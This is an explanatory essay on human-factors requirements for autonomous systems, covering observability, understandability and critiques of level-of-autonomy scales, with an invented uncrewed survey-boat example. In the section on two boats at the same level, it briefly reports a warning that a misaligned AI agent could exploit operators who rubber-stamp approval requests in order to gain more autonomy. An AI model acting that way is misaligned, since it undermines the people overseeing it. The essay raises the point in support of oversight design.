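# Design requirements that make autonomous systems understandable and observable to operators

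## What the four requirements mean and what an operator does

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions within set bounds without a command for each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones that fly their own routes, chemical plants under automatic control and software agents that work through a list of tasks. Such systems usually have an operator, a person who directs or supervises the system while it works and may have to intervene. Specialists in human factors (or ergonomics), the study of how people and machines work together, want the system to be usable, useful, understandable and observable for the operator.

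*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists usability, usefulness, understandability and observability as requirements while arguing against ranking machines by level of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues regret having to repeat these requirements, and they don't define any of them. This section therefore takes its definition of usability from an international standard, usefulness from the record of how automation affected people's work, and understandability and observability from researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms.

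### The operator's job

This example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the four requirements. A company uses four uncrewed boats to map the floor of a bay. Each boat carries a sonar and follows parallel lines three kilometres long at two metres per second, so each line takes twenty-five minutes. Ferries, yachts and fishing boats also cross the bay. When a survey boat's radar or camera detects one, the software slows the survey boat or turns it aside, then later returns it to its line, without a command from anyone. One operator ashore watches all four boats on a screen for a six-hour shift and can reach each of them by radio link.

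Before launch, the operator sets goals: which part of the bay comes first, how near the boats may go to the ferry lane, and what weather ends the day's work. The operator then monitors the boats, mostly without incident. At some point the operator notices a possible problem, such as boat 3 leaving its line three times in ten minutes, and has to find out whether anything is wrong. If so, the operator redirects the boat, stops it, or steers it by remote control. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the same change for a household robot, where the person still has a role, which becomes setting goals and then monitoring and controlling the robot's progress.

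The operator also loses the information that comes with steering by hand. A helmsman aboard boat 3 would feel the rudder pull and hear the engine labour. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, explains this loss with control theory. A controlled system has a desired state, a means of moving towards it, and feedback for comparing the actual state with the desired one. A person who controls by hand is part of this feedback loop and stays informed just by doing the work. Once a machine takes over the control, the person is outside the loop and no longer gets information this way. Norman cites a study of a paper mill where operators used to walk the floor, smelling and hearing the process, but now sit above it in a soundproof glass room. Their meters and displays do not give them the same information.

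### Usable and useful

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 9241, gives the standard definition of usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals in a specified context with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach the goals. Efficiency is the results relative to the resources spent, typically time, human effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. ISO confirmed the text in 2023, so it is still current.

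ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and states in a note that it is not an attribute of the product. Whether the boat screen is usable therefore depends on the context. It may be usable for a trained operator supervising two boats in daylight but unusable for the same operator with four boats in fog. The context also determines how much time the operator has, and working within that time is often the hardest part of supervising a machine. An autonomous system is usable if the operator can do the job accurately, in the time available and without undue effort.

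A first version of the boat screen (invented, like the three that follow) meets the other three requirements but is not usable. It shows where each boat is, what it will do next and why, and the four boats finish the bay in half the time the company's old crewed launch took. But to give a boat a new line, the operator has to type the coordinates of both ends, thirty-two digits in all, and start again after any wrong digit. ISO would call a mistyped digit a "use error", a term it prefers to "human error" because "human error" implies that the user is to blame.

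A system is useful if the work as a whole goes better with it than without it, counting its failures and side effects. Both matter because automation often helps one part of the work and causes problems in another. Bradshaw and colleagues reuse a table from a 1997 handbook chapter that compares the promised benefits of automation with what people experienced. Designers expect to free the operator by moving work to the machine, but new mental work appears, often at the wrong times. They expect the machine to focus the operator's attention, but the operator has more threads to follow. They also expect the operator to need less knowledge, but the job requires new knowledge. Even a real gain may not ease the operator's work, since organisations tend to use it to speed up the pace, a pattern that Woods and his co-author Erik Hollnagel named the law of stretched systems. The table gives no rates,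 so a buyer can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how much of it there will be.

The second boat screen is pleasant to use. The operator assigns a line with one finger stroke and sees each planned turn with its reason. But the boats give way to everything within five hundred metres and leave so many gaps in the map that the company sends out the crewed launch to fill them. The survey takes longer than it would have with the launch alone, so the system is useless despite its good screen.

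How much usability and usefulness overlap here depends on how one states the goal. The second screen easily passes ISO's test of effectiveness if the goal is to supervise four boats, but fails it if the goal is to map the bay. Interface designers will naturally state the narrower goal, which is a good reason to keep usefulness as a separate requirement.

### Understandable

People who work with a machine form a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves and why. According to Norman, they build this model from the "system image", which is the information available to them from the system, its surroundings and their instructions. After someone sends a command to an automatic system, only feedback can update the model. There is therefore a gap between what a display shows and what the operator understands from it, and designers have trouble noticing this gap because they already know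 how the machine works.

In a later essay, *The Four Fundamental Principles of Human-Centered Design and Application*, Norman holds that a conceptual model only has to be "good enough" to guide the right behaviour, and that a complex system may need several models of its different aspects. He also thinks misunderstanding a system can be worse than not understanding it, because people who lack a model know that they lack one, while people with a wrong model don't know it is wrong.

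An operator understands a system well enough when they know why it acts as it does and where its competence ends. The second is easy to neglect. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that software may perform very well in the circumstances its designers had in mind and fail badly when the context changes. Woods (2025), in the lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine does what is right according to its model of the world, but it cannot detect that the model doesn't match the world it is in. The operator may be able to notice the mismatch if they know what the model leaves out.

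The third boat screen shows each boat's track for the next ten minutes as a dotted line. The operator can see that boat 3 will swing north in forty seconds, can change the plan with a touch, and on ordinary days finishes the survey early. But the operator can't tell whether boat 3 is giving way to a yacht or to glare that the camera software has mistaken for one. The operator also can't learn from the screen or the training that the boats cannot detect floating nets. So although the operator can see everything the boats do, they don't understand enough of it to judge when to step in.

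### Observable

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call automated agents observable when users can follow the agents' current activity, anticipate their next actions, and relate both to the state of the process. "Turning twenty degrees to port" means little to an operator who can't relate it to the ferry, the shoal and the unfinished line. The operator also needs to see progress, because a boat may be doing exactly what it should and still be falling behind.

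Norman describes two cases of what happens without it. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it could compensate no further. The crew then had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, severely damaged. In another incident an airliner leaked fuel from one wing while the autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance. The crew found out because the second officer remarked on a puzzling fuel gauge. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

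Norman blames poor feedback rather than "overautomation." He asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands the flying to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, the task is automated in both cases, but the first officer would probably have mentioned at some point that the plane needed more and more correction. Norman thinks designers leave such remarks out of their machines partly because they lack sensitivity and partly for a more natural reason: the automation functions as requested without them, so the designer's task looks finished.

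Norman's argument rests on a handful of incidents and a thought experiment that he still hoped to run as a real one. His most interesting case involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing approach. The first officer did not notice, because this captain rarely answered callouts anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes this as proof that a lack of feedback is dangerous with or without a machine, and he seems right. The same evidence also weakens the idea that a human first officer can be counted on to speak up. Feedback between people depends on training and rank, so a machine modeled on a crew that communicates poorly would be no improvement.

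The fourth boat screen shows each boat as a green dot labeled AUTO. The operator has had weeks of training and knows the boats' rules and blind spots by heart. Each command takes one touch, and the survey goes much faster than it could with the launch. Then a rope catches on boat 2's propeller shaft. The software keeps the boat on its line by adding a little more throttle and rudder every minute, and the dot stays green until the rudder can't turn any further.

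### A complete log is not enough

The creeping angle of boat 2's rudder was on record all along, but an operator would have had to find it among many other values. If each of the four boats logs forty values ten times a second, together they produce 1,600 numbers a second. The crew of the leaking airliner also had the information they needed, because that kind of autopilot moves the real control wheel, and the wheel was visibly off centre. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the incident in a NASA flight simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although this time he had read the accident report.

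*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) describes the data availability paradox, in which access to data keeps growing but the ability to interpret them does not. It quotes a 1983 investigation that found the necessary data were "physically available" but not "operationally effective". After lightning struck Apollo 12, so many alarm lights came on in mission control that they did not help one controller work out what had gone wrong.

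Woods and colleagues reproduce a printout from an Ohio radio telescope, fifty columns of digits and letters, on which the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" in 1977. The characters 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column meant that a signal had risen to thirty times the background level and fallen again, the pattern a fixed source in the sky would produce as the telescope swept past. Someone who does not know the code, or does not know that years of printouts had shown only weak random noise, sees a mass of characters. The same data may therefore be observable to one person and not to another. Woods and colleagues also stress that success like Ehman's is fragile, because it takes great expertise and even experts miss things.

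Control theory uses "observable" in a narrower sense, to describe a system whose internal state can be worked out from its outputs. For example, if a boat's state is its position and speed, a record of its positions over time is enough, because the speed can be calculated from them. With only a record of its speeds, one can't calculate where the boat started, so its position remains unknown. The formal theory belongs to linear algebra, and O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a chapter for software engineers, notes that it treats observability and controllability as mathematical duals.

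In this sense the 1,600 numbers a second may well make the boats observable. This definition requires only that the calculation exist, but the operator has to finish it before the ferry arrives. Hebert (2024), in *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, written for a company that sells monitoring software, compares the control-theory definition with one from cognitive systems engineering, which counts the work of extracting meaning as part of observability. He illustrates the difference with two versions of a painting, a bare outline and a jigsaw with every piece present. The jigsaw holds all the data, but a newcomer learns far more from a glance at the outline. Hebert concedes that the outline is also incomplete, and an operator with a puzzling fault will at some point want the full data.

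### Predictable and directable

A system is predictable if the operator can tell beforehand what it will do in a given situation. Bradshaw and colleagues say that every member of a team, human or machine, must be able to observe, understand and predict the others. The dotted line on the third boat screen helps the operator predict the next ten minutes. An operator who also understands the boats can predict further ahead, and can say at breakfast how boat 1 will behave if the noon ferry leaves early.

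A system is directable if the operator can redirect, limit or stop it in time. Christoffersen and Woods name observability and directability as the two characteristics that designers have to build in from the beginning, and a hypothetical example shows why a system needs both. Boat 4 begins a turn that will put it in front of a ferry ninety seconds later. The operator takes twenty seconds to notice the turn, thirty to recognize it as a mistake and ten to give the stop command. The radio link adds five seconds, and the boat takes forty to stop. The total is 105 seconds, so the boat stops fifteen seconds too late even though the stop button works. If the screen had shown the intended turn thirty seconds before it began, the operator could have stopped the boat with fifteen seconds to spare.

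### Why more capable machines need more of this

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that these demands do not shrink as machines improve. They divide autonomy into two dimensions: self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A boat that is low on both is a burden because the operator does most of the work. If a boat could handle the bay but must ask permission for each turn, the result is under-reliance. The essay's own example is the early Mars rovers, which NASA steered in detail through a large team of engineers because a failure would have cost so much. Giving a boat more freedom than it can handle results in over-trust.

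The essay places the problems of observability and understandability in the remaining case, where the boat has plenty of both, in good balance. Operators stay informed about a weak machine because it needs their help all the time. A strong one acts for long stretches without any contact, and if its designers have provided no signals that let people follow and anticipate it, it becomes what David Woods calls "strong silent automation".

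By Norman's reasoning, a machine that never failed and could handle every situation would need no operator, and so no feedback. He sees the danger at an intermediate level of intelligence, high enough to take over the work but too low to deal with every abnormality, and he would make the automation either less intelligent or more so. In a later essay on automated cars, he repeats that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent. Bainbridge (1983), a classic paper on industrial process control, had already described the usual arrangement, in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator is on duty because someone expects the machine to reach its limits. On Norman's view, the need for feedback rises with capability and disappears only when the machine is perfect. Bradshaw and colleagues do not believe a machine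 can reach that point, because no machine or person is competent in every task and situation.

Woods reports more recent aviation evidence that supports the same conclusion. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen incidents and accidents, tracing what each automated system contributed as events unfolded. Some systems hid the misbehaviour of others. Some compensated for another system's fault but put the aircraft into unusual states that made recovery even harder for the crew. Woods concludes that having people monitor automation that itself monitors other automation creates new demands for observability. Because the study covers only cases in which something went wrong, it cannot show how often silent compensation prevented an accident. Norman also acknowledges that accident rates fell as automation spread.

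The same pattern can occur in the invented bay. Suppose the company adds a program that moves survey lines to another boat whenever one falls behind. The rope on boat 2's shaft slows the boat, so the program gives boat 2's next two lines to boat 4, and the operator's screen still shows the survey on schedule.

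## What a level of autonomy tells a designer and what it leaves out

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that ranks systems by how much the machine does without a person. Many engineers call this a "level of automation." Buyers and regulators like levels because a single number seems enough to identify what kind of machine they have. Bradshaw and colleagues think a designer can learn very little from that number about what the operator needs. Whether they are right depends on the scale, because different scales rank different things.

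### What each scale ranks

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels are ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At level 1 the person decides without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer gives advice, first by working out the options and then by recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person. At level 7 it must report what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10, in the wording most later authors use, the computer decides everything and ignores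 the person.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces a machine's single level of automation with a separate level for each of four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Two hypothetical boats show why this is useful. On one, the software detects every vessel and calculates how close it will pass, and the operator chooses the manoeuvre. On the other, the operator searches the camera pictures for traffic and types in what is there, and the software chooses the manoeuvre and carries it out. On a single scale, both boats might be rated half automated, although their operators have quite different jobs.

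The usual scale for road vehicles is J3016, published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its six levels are based on which duties pass from the driver to the system. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system also monitors the road, in the conditions its designers specified, but the driver must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself. A Level 5 system has no restrictions on where or when it can drive. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the latest revision clarified the line between Levels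 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the scale for software agents that the 2026 proposals discussed below use most. It defines each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its "operator" directs all the work, whereas an operator in human factors may only supervise. The paper describes one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

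At L1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At L2, the user and agent divide the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3, the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control. At L4, the agent interrupts the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or when it needs the user to approve a consequential step. At L5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

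Only the user's role changes between these five versions, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with an earlier AI scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). On the earlier scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng's scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A Level 3 car drives itself until it signals that it needs help.

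### What the definitions require

A scale could include the four requirements in its definitions, for example by reserving a level for machines that show their next action. The table shows whether each definition includes them.

| Scale | Usable? | Useful? | Understandable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, ten levels | No. Level 6 allows time for a veto but doesn't require an easy way to give one | No | No. The computer reports what it did, not why | Partly. Levels 6 and 7 require notice or a report; levels 8 to 10 permit silence |
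| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a level for each of four stages | No | No | No | Only as far as the chosen level requires a report |
| SAE International, J3016, six levels | No. Level 3 assumes a driver who is able to respond | No | No | One message, the Level 3 request to take over |
| Feng and colleagues, five user roles | No | No | No, though consultation at L3 gives the user a chance to ask | Logs at L5, which the user may or may not be able to follow |

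The 1978 scale comes closest to requiring observability, but its top levels rank machines partly by how little they tell the operator. A machine that moves from level 7 to level 8 gains no new ability. It still does the whole job, but it reports what it did only when asked, and at level 9 it may not report even then. A planner who reads the scale as a ladder of progress could easily mistake this silence for an advance, when it is the fault that Woods named "strong silent automation". Even the report that level 7 requires may come too late to be useful, because it only has to cover what the computer has done, not what it will do next.

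J3016 has a similar gap at Level 2. The driver is responsible for noticing whatever the system misses, but the definition does not require the car to show what it has detected. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their own levels. The user in their L2 example can see all of the agent's work, but they offer such examples as descriptions, not rules. For L5, they leave open what monitoring tools would let a user know when to press the off-switch.

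### Two boats at the same level

In the invented bay, boats 1 and 3 have the same software for avoiding traffic but displays from different suppliers. Both turn aside without the operator's approval and send a report when they do, which puts them at level 7 of the 1978 scale. Both can also stop safely without the operator's help, which would make them Level 4 if J3016 covered boats. When boat 1 turns, the screen shows its new track and the words "yacht ahead, back on line in 3 minutes", while boat 3's label changes from LINE to AUTO when it turns.

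The camera software on each boat mistakes glare for a yacht, and the boat turns towards a sandbank that the operator knows about but that is missing from the boat's chart. It will reach the sandbank in ninety seconds. Once the operator decides to stop the boat, the command, the radio link and the stop take fifty-five seconds, as they did for boat 4 and the ferry. On boat 1, the operator reads the cause of the turn, sees no yacht in the camera picture and decides to stop, all within ten seconds, so the boat stops with twenty-five seconds to spare. On boat 3, the operator has to open a log, find the detection and compare it with the radar, which takes sixty seconds. The total is then 115 seconds, so boat 3 runs aground before it can stop.

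A strict assessor might put boat 3 at level 8, reasoning that its operator has to ask to learn anything. The boats would then be at different levels, but only because the assessor had decided how much a report must contain, which the scale doesn't specify.

Lowering boat 3's level of autonomy wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose the company makes it ask permission for every turn, at level 5, with the message "ALTER COURSE? YES / NO". The operator would have the final say but still couldn't tell a yacht from glare. By the fortieth message of the shift, they would probably press YES without looking. Feng and colleagues warn that their approvers may likewise rubber-stamp requests, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with the user's, could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

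### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

American defence planners tried to use levels of autonomy as a plan for development. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the Secretary of Defense on uncrewed vehicles reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded. It found them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive, and advised planners to stop using levels this way.

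The task force read Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment of a mission, and it faulted planners, not Sheridan, for turning them into a series of milestones. The planners treated a vehicle as operating at one level throughout a mission, and each level as a harder engineering problem than the last. But a mission consists of many functions that run at the same time, and each may have its own division of work. A drone can hold its course by itself while a person decides where to point the camera, so the drone is at two levels at once. The task force also objected that such milestones direct money and programming effort to the computer, so designers neglect the tools that would confirm to operators and commanders that the system is pursuing the mission's priorities.

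The Defense Science Board recommended examining every design from three views instead of using levels of autonomy. The first covers which decisions the operator of a single vehicle, the leader of a team and the commander of the mission each share with a computer. The second covers the phases of the mission, since launching, working and returning call for different kinds of help. The third covers what the whole system loses when one part gains autonomy. The board listed five such trade-offs, including one between following a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer holds.

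In the invented bay, the program that gives boat 2's lines to boat 4 makes this trade, since it keeps the survey on schedule but hides the rope on the propeller shaft. The task force illustrates a different trade-off, between performing very well on expected missions and adapting to unexpected ones. Planners expected drones to keep about twenty patrols in the air, but demand rose to eighty-five around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.

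The three views would have led a design team to ask who needs to know what about boat 3. But they don't include a requirement that the operator be able to follow what the boat is doing, so a team using the framework would still have to add one. The task force drew on Woods's research and cites it at several points. Woods also co-wrote the 2013 essay that cites the task force's findings as support, so the two documents are not independent sources. Both rely on a review of programmes and the judgement of experienced people, and nobody compared projects with and without levels.

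### Testing the objections

The 2013 essay adds seven objections. The most damaging, if it holds, is that levels are not consistently ordinal, so one can't always say which of two arrangements is higher. Airlines' experience provides some evidence for this. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, several airlines began with rigid definitions of cockpit automation levels. But pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, and the combinations form no single order. After some experience, the airlines let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

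A scale needs an order, and J3016 mostly has one because each level adds to the duties of the one below. But it ranks only duties, so a shuttle that drives slowly around one campus without a driver is at Level 4, above a Level 2 car that steers itself on any motorway. J3016 also counts only systems that drive on a sustained basis. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that this excludes automatic emergency braking, so a car that brakes by itself to prevent a crash can still be at Level 0.

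Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels equate very different kinds of work and encourage the belief that a machine can take over part of a person's work without changing the rest. This is a good argument against giving a whole machine one number. It is weaker against the four stages that Parasuraman and his co-authors had proposed thirteen years earlier, which at least separate analysis from action. But the stages don't cover teamwork, such as boat 2 signalling to boat 4 that it has fallen behind.

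Two more objections concern how people read levels. The first is that autonomy depends on context, since a boat that needs no help in an empty bay may need a lot in a ferry lane. This objection applies to levels stated without their conditions, but a scale can include them, as J3016 does by attaching a description of the operating conditions to every level that has limits. The second is that levels encourage oversimplified thinking, for example by making simultaneous activities look like a sequence. The essay cites earlier research on how people simplify complex subjects, but no test of whether levels make engineers oversimplify more.

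A designer could describe the system accurately by giving each function its own level in each phase of the mission. A survey boat with six functions and three phases would then have eighteen levels instead of the single number that made levels attractive.

The objection that levels are insufficient for present and future problems applies only to people who expect levels to be sufficient. Jamieson and Skraaning give two examples from their own work on highly automated nuclear plants: whether the crew should deal with many small automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to that agent or everyone should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

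The essay's last objection is that levels do little to help designers turn a study of the operator's work into working software. This is a problem for levels as a design method or roadmap, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify a finished machine. Oil-drilling engineers seem to have had the same experience. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger said his technical group had spent five or six meetings on two scales, one of them the 1978 scale. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. This account comes from Jamieson, who was there and is a critic of levels, and silence at a workshop is weak evidence. But the engineers had machines to build and had spent a fair amount of time on the idea.

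### Why the requirements have to be stated again

The four requirements come from the sixth objection. Bradshaw and colleagues write that the concept of levels isn't "human-centered", and that if it were, they wouldn't have to repeat that technologies must be usable, useful, understandable and observable. The reasoning is that if a scale started from people's needs, a machine's place on it would already show whether an operator could see what the machine is doing and make sense of it. Designers who know a machine's level still have to ask those questions separately, so the scale did not start from people's needs.

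The essay quotes a 2007 survey of research on robots that reaches the opposite verdict. In it, Goodrich and Schultz call the level of autonomy perhaps the most human-centred use of the concept of autonomy. The two sides seem to mean different things by "human-centred". A scale may be human-centred because it describes the person's part in the work, as the 1978 scale does at every step, or because it specifies what the person needs in order to do that part well. The 1978 scale specifies few such needs beyond notice and reports.

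The scale of Feng and colleagues, published twelve years after the essay, is a useful test because it defines every level by what the user does. Few scales could be more centred on people in the first sense. Yet someone who knows that an agent is at L4 knows only that it will occasionally ask for approval, not whether the user will understand the question. Bradshaw and colleagues were therefore right that the requirements need stating separately, but their explanation is too narrow. Any scale that records a division of work, even one centred on people, will leave out the four requirements because it records who does a task and not how well anyone can do it.

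This is harmless as long as everyone remembers it, but it causes problems when a contract specifies a level instead of requirements. A company that orders "a Level 4 boat" has no grounds to complain if the supplier delivers boat 3.

A few years later, the Defense Science Board restated similar requirements in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which lists low levels of observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems. An auditable machine keeps an understandable record of the reasoning behind its actions. The board expected observability and directability to arrive soon, but mutual predictability between people and machines only in the long term.

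The study also describes airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew wanted to stay on the glide path to the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing. Knowing the autopilot's level of autonomy would not have warned the crew that it was flying a go-around. The 2016 study cites the 2013 essay, so it is evidence that defence planners knew of the argument, but not that they reached it independently.

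### The 2018 debate

David Kaber of North Carolina State University gave the strongest defence of levels while also criticising them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber had worked on levels for years and had published a scale with Mica Endsley in 1999. In the paper, he conceded that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, and that models built on levels might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He also wrote that the theory has little importance for design if observed performance cannot be connected to it.

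Kaber nevertheless wanted to improve levels rather than abandon them. He proposed more detailed scales that would describe how each level affects people's performance, workload and awareness, in normal operation and when something fails. He argued that, in the meantime, levels are convenient, designers have nothing better from human factors research, and the car industry's adoption of J3016 shows that practitioners find them useful.

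Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions isn't useful, especially for safety-critical machines. Only four of the eighteen experiments in a well-known 2014 analysis of the degree of automation had participants who were not students, and in those four Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign that levels predict how people perform in complex work. They accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks. They also argue that a theory can be wrong even when nobody has a better one, and that insisting on a replacement discourages people from looking. This seems right about theories, but it doesn't help the engineer Kaber had in mind, who has to choose a design this month.

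The other replies disagreed on whether to repair levels or start from something else. Endsley defended the level of automation as a key decision in designing any autonomous system. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that his trade-off model of the degree of automation could meet some of Kaber's concerns if it were simplified in some places and elaborated in others. Sheridan also commented, forty years after the scale that bears his name. Christopher Miller warned that designers lose something when they divide a continuous range into steps, even in a good scheme.

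Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich wanted designers to start from how people and machines depend on each other. They had been moving towards this view since *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, in which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that rival methods for making robots more cooperative all still used levels of autonomy as their benchmark. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* summarises John Lee's view that people who use levels ask "who does what", while those who focus on interdependence ask "how to work together".

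A design team has to answer both of Lee's questions, and it is hard to discuss the second before settling the first. The weakest part of the defence is the appeal to J3016, whose popularity shows that the industry wanted common terms but not that a level predicts what a driver will notice.

### What levels remain good for

Common terms are still useful. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 first gave engineers a shared vocabulary and later expanded to include the human roles in automated driving. This vocabulary also matters to the person at the wheel, because the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether the car may prompt them to take over, which is arguably the most important fact about their job.

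A designer can also use the level to identify which information the operator will need, but must still work out the details. If a survey boat asks for approval to turn, the operator must know the reason before the turn starts. If the boat goes ahead unless the operator objects, they need the same reason and enough warning to object, which in the invented bay must allow for a five-second radio link. If it acts alone and reports afterwards, they need to follow its progress closely enough to notice when it is failing. A specification might therefore give the level of each function first, then the display, time limit and test that go with it.

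Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly adapt autonomy levels to AI agents and use them to sort and oversee those agents. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer has to renew the certificate if the tools or environment change, which answers the objection about context quite well. Certificates would also help people who combine agents, because a group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, and a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that people could hardly steer or audit it.

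To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at L5. If not, a user first gives approvals, then answers questions, then takes on more of the work in each round until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed gives the level, and an L1 rating can take five rounds. An agent built to work alone will also fail the first round if it isn't good enough at the tasks, a weakness of the method that they do not discuss. The test therefore measures competence as well as design, although their scale was meant to separate the two.

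*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, from four dimensions of authority and maps them to ranges on the 1978 scale. Each level therefore summarises several separate judgements, which a reader can look up. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's five levels to classify the agents a company builds for itself, with stricter controls at higher levels.

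That is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but a lower level may not mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues judge that an L4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that can do so by itself. The TrustX framework also shortens Feng's definition of L5 to an agent whose user can only monitor it. The full definition includes an emergency off-switch, which a team working only from the summary might leave out.

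## Deciding what to automate so that the result is useful

Whether a system is useful depends largely on which parts of the work the machine will do, which designers decide before they design any screens. Human factors specialists call this decision function allocation. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to researchers of the 1940s, who tried to list the strengths of people and of machines so that designers could give each function to the better performer. To do this properly, a designer needs data on how well people would perform each task under the conditions of the new design. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 review which judged that such data did not exist and probably never would. Designers therefore have to work with estimates, though even rough ones can reveal a bad plan.

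### Listing the functions

The team can start by listing every function in the work, with who does it on a normal day and who takes over when the usual performer fails. Part of the list for the invented bay might look like this.

| Function | On a normal day | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect other vessels | Boat | Operator, from the camera and radar pictures |
| Choose and make a turn | Boat | Operator, by remote control |
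| Return to the survey line | Boat | Operator, who enters a new line |
| Notice a rope on the propeller shaft | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fill gaps in the map | Crew of the old launch | The same crew, on a later day |

Nobody has the job in the fourth row. The last column relies on the operator three times, which works if only one boat fails. But fog may blind all four cameras in the same minute, and one person can steer only one boat by remote control. The other three boats need a safe response that doesn't involve the operator, such as stopping where they are.

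The team can then compare the total work with and without the machine. Suppose the old launch mapped the bay in forty hours with a crew of three, which is 120 person-hours. The boats need thirty hours from the operator and thirty from a technician who launches, recovers and repairs them. If the launch and its crew then spend eight hours filling gaps, the total is 84 person-hours and the company saves 36. If the gaps take twenty hours, the total is 120 and the company saves nothing. A team that counted only the operator's time would report a saving of three quarters in both cases.

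In *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) want military buyers to make this kind of comparison. They would require analysts to test and cost the whole work system, including its crews and organisation, because assessing the technology alone gives a biased picture of eventual cost and performance.

### The substitution myth

Adding up work hours can mislead if the remaining jobs have changed. The substitution myth is the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automating a subtask redistributes the work and makes people and machines depend on each other in new ways. They criticise a US Navy programme that began with the belief that more autonomous machines would let smaller crews run large ships. They say its developers gave too little thought to how the remaining sailors would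 work with the machines. They accept that removing people can be a sound goal in some manufacturing jobs. NASA also had a good reason to leave people out of the control loop of distant spacecraft, because a radio command might arrive too late in an emergency.

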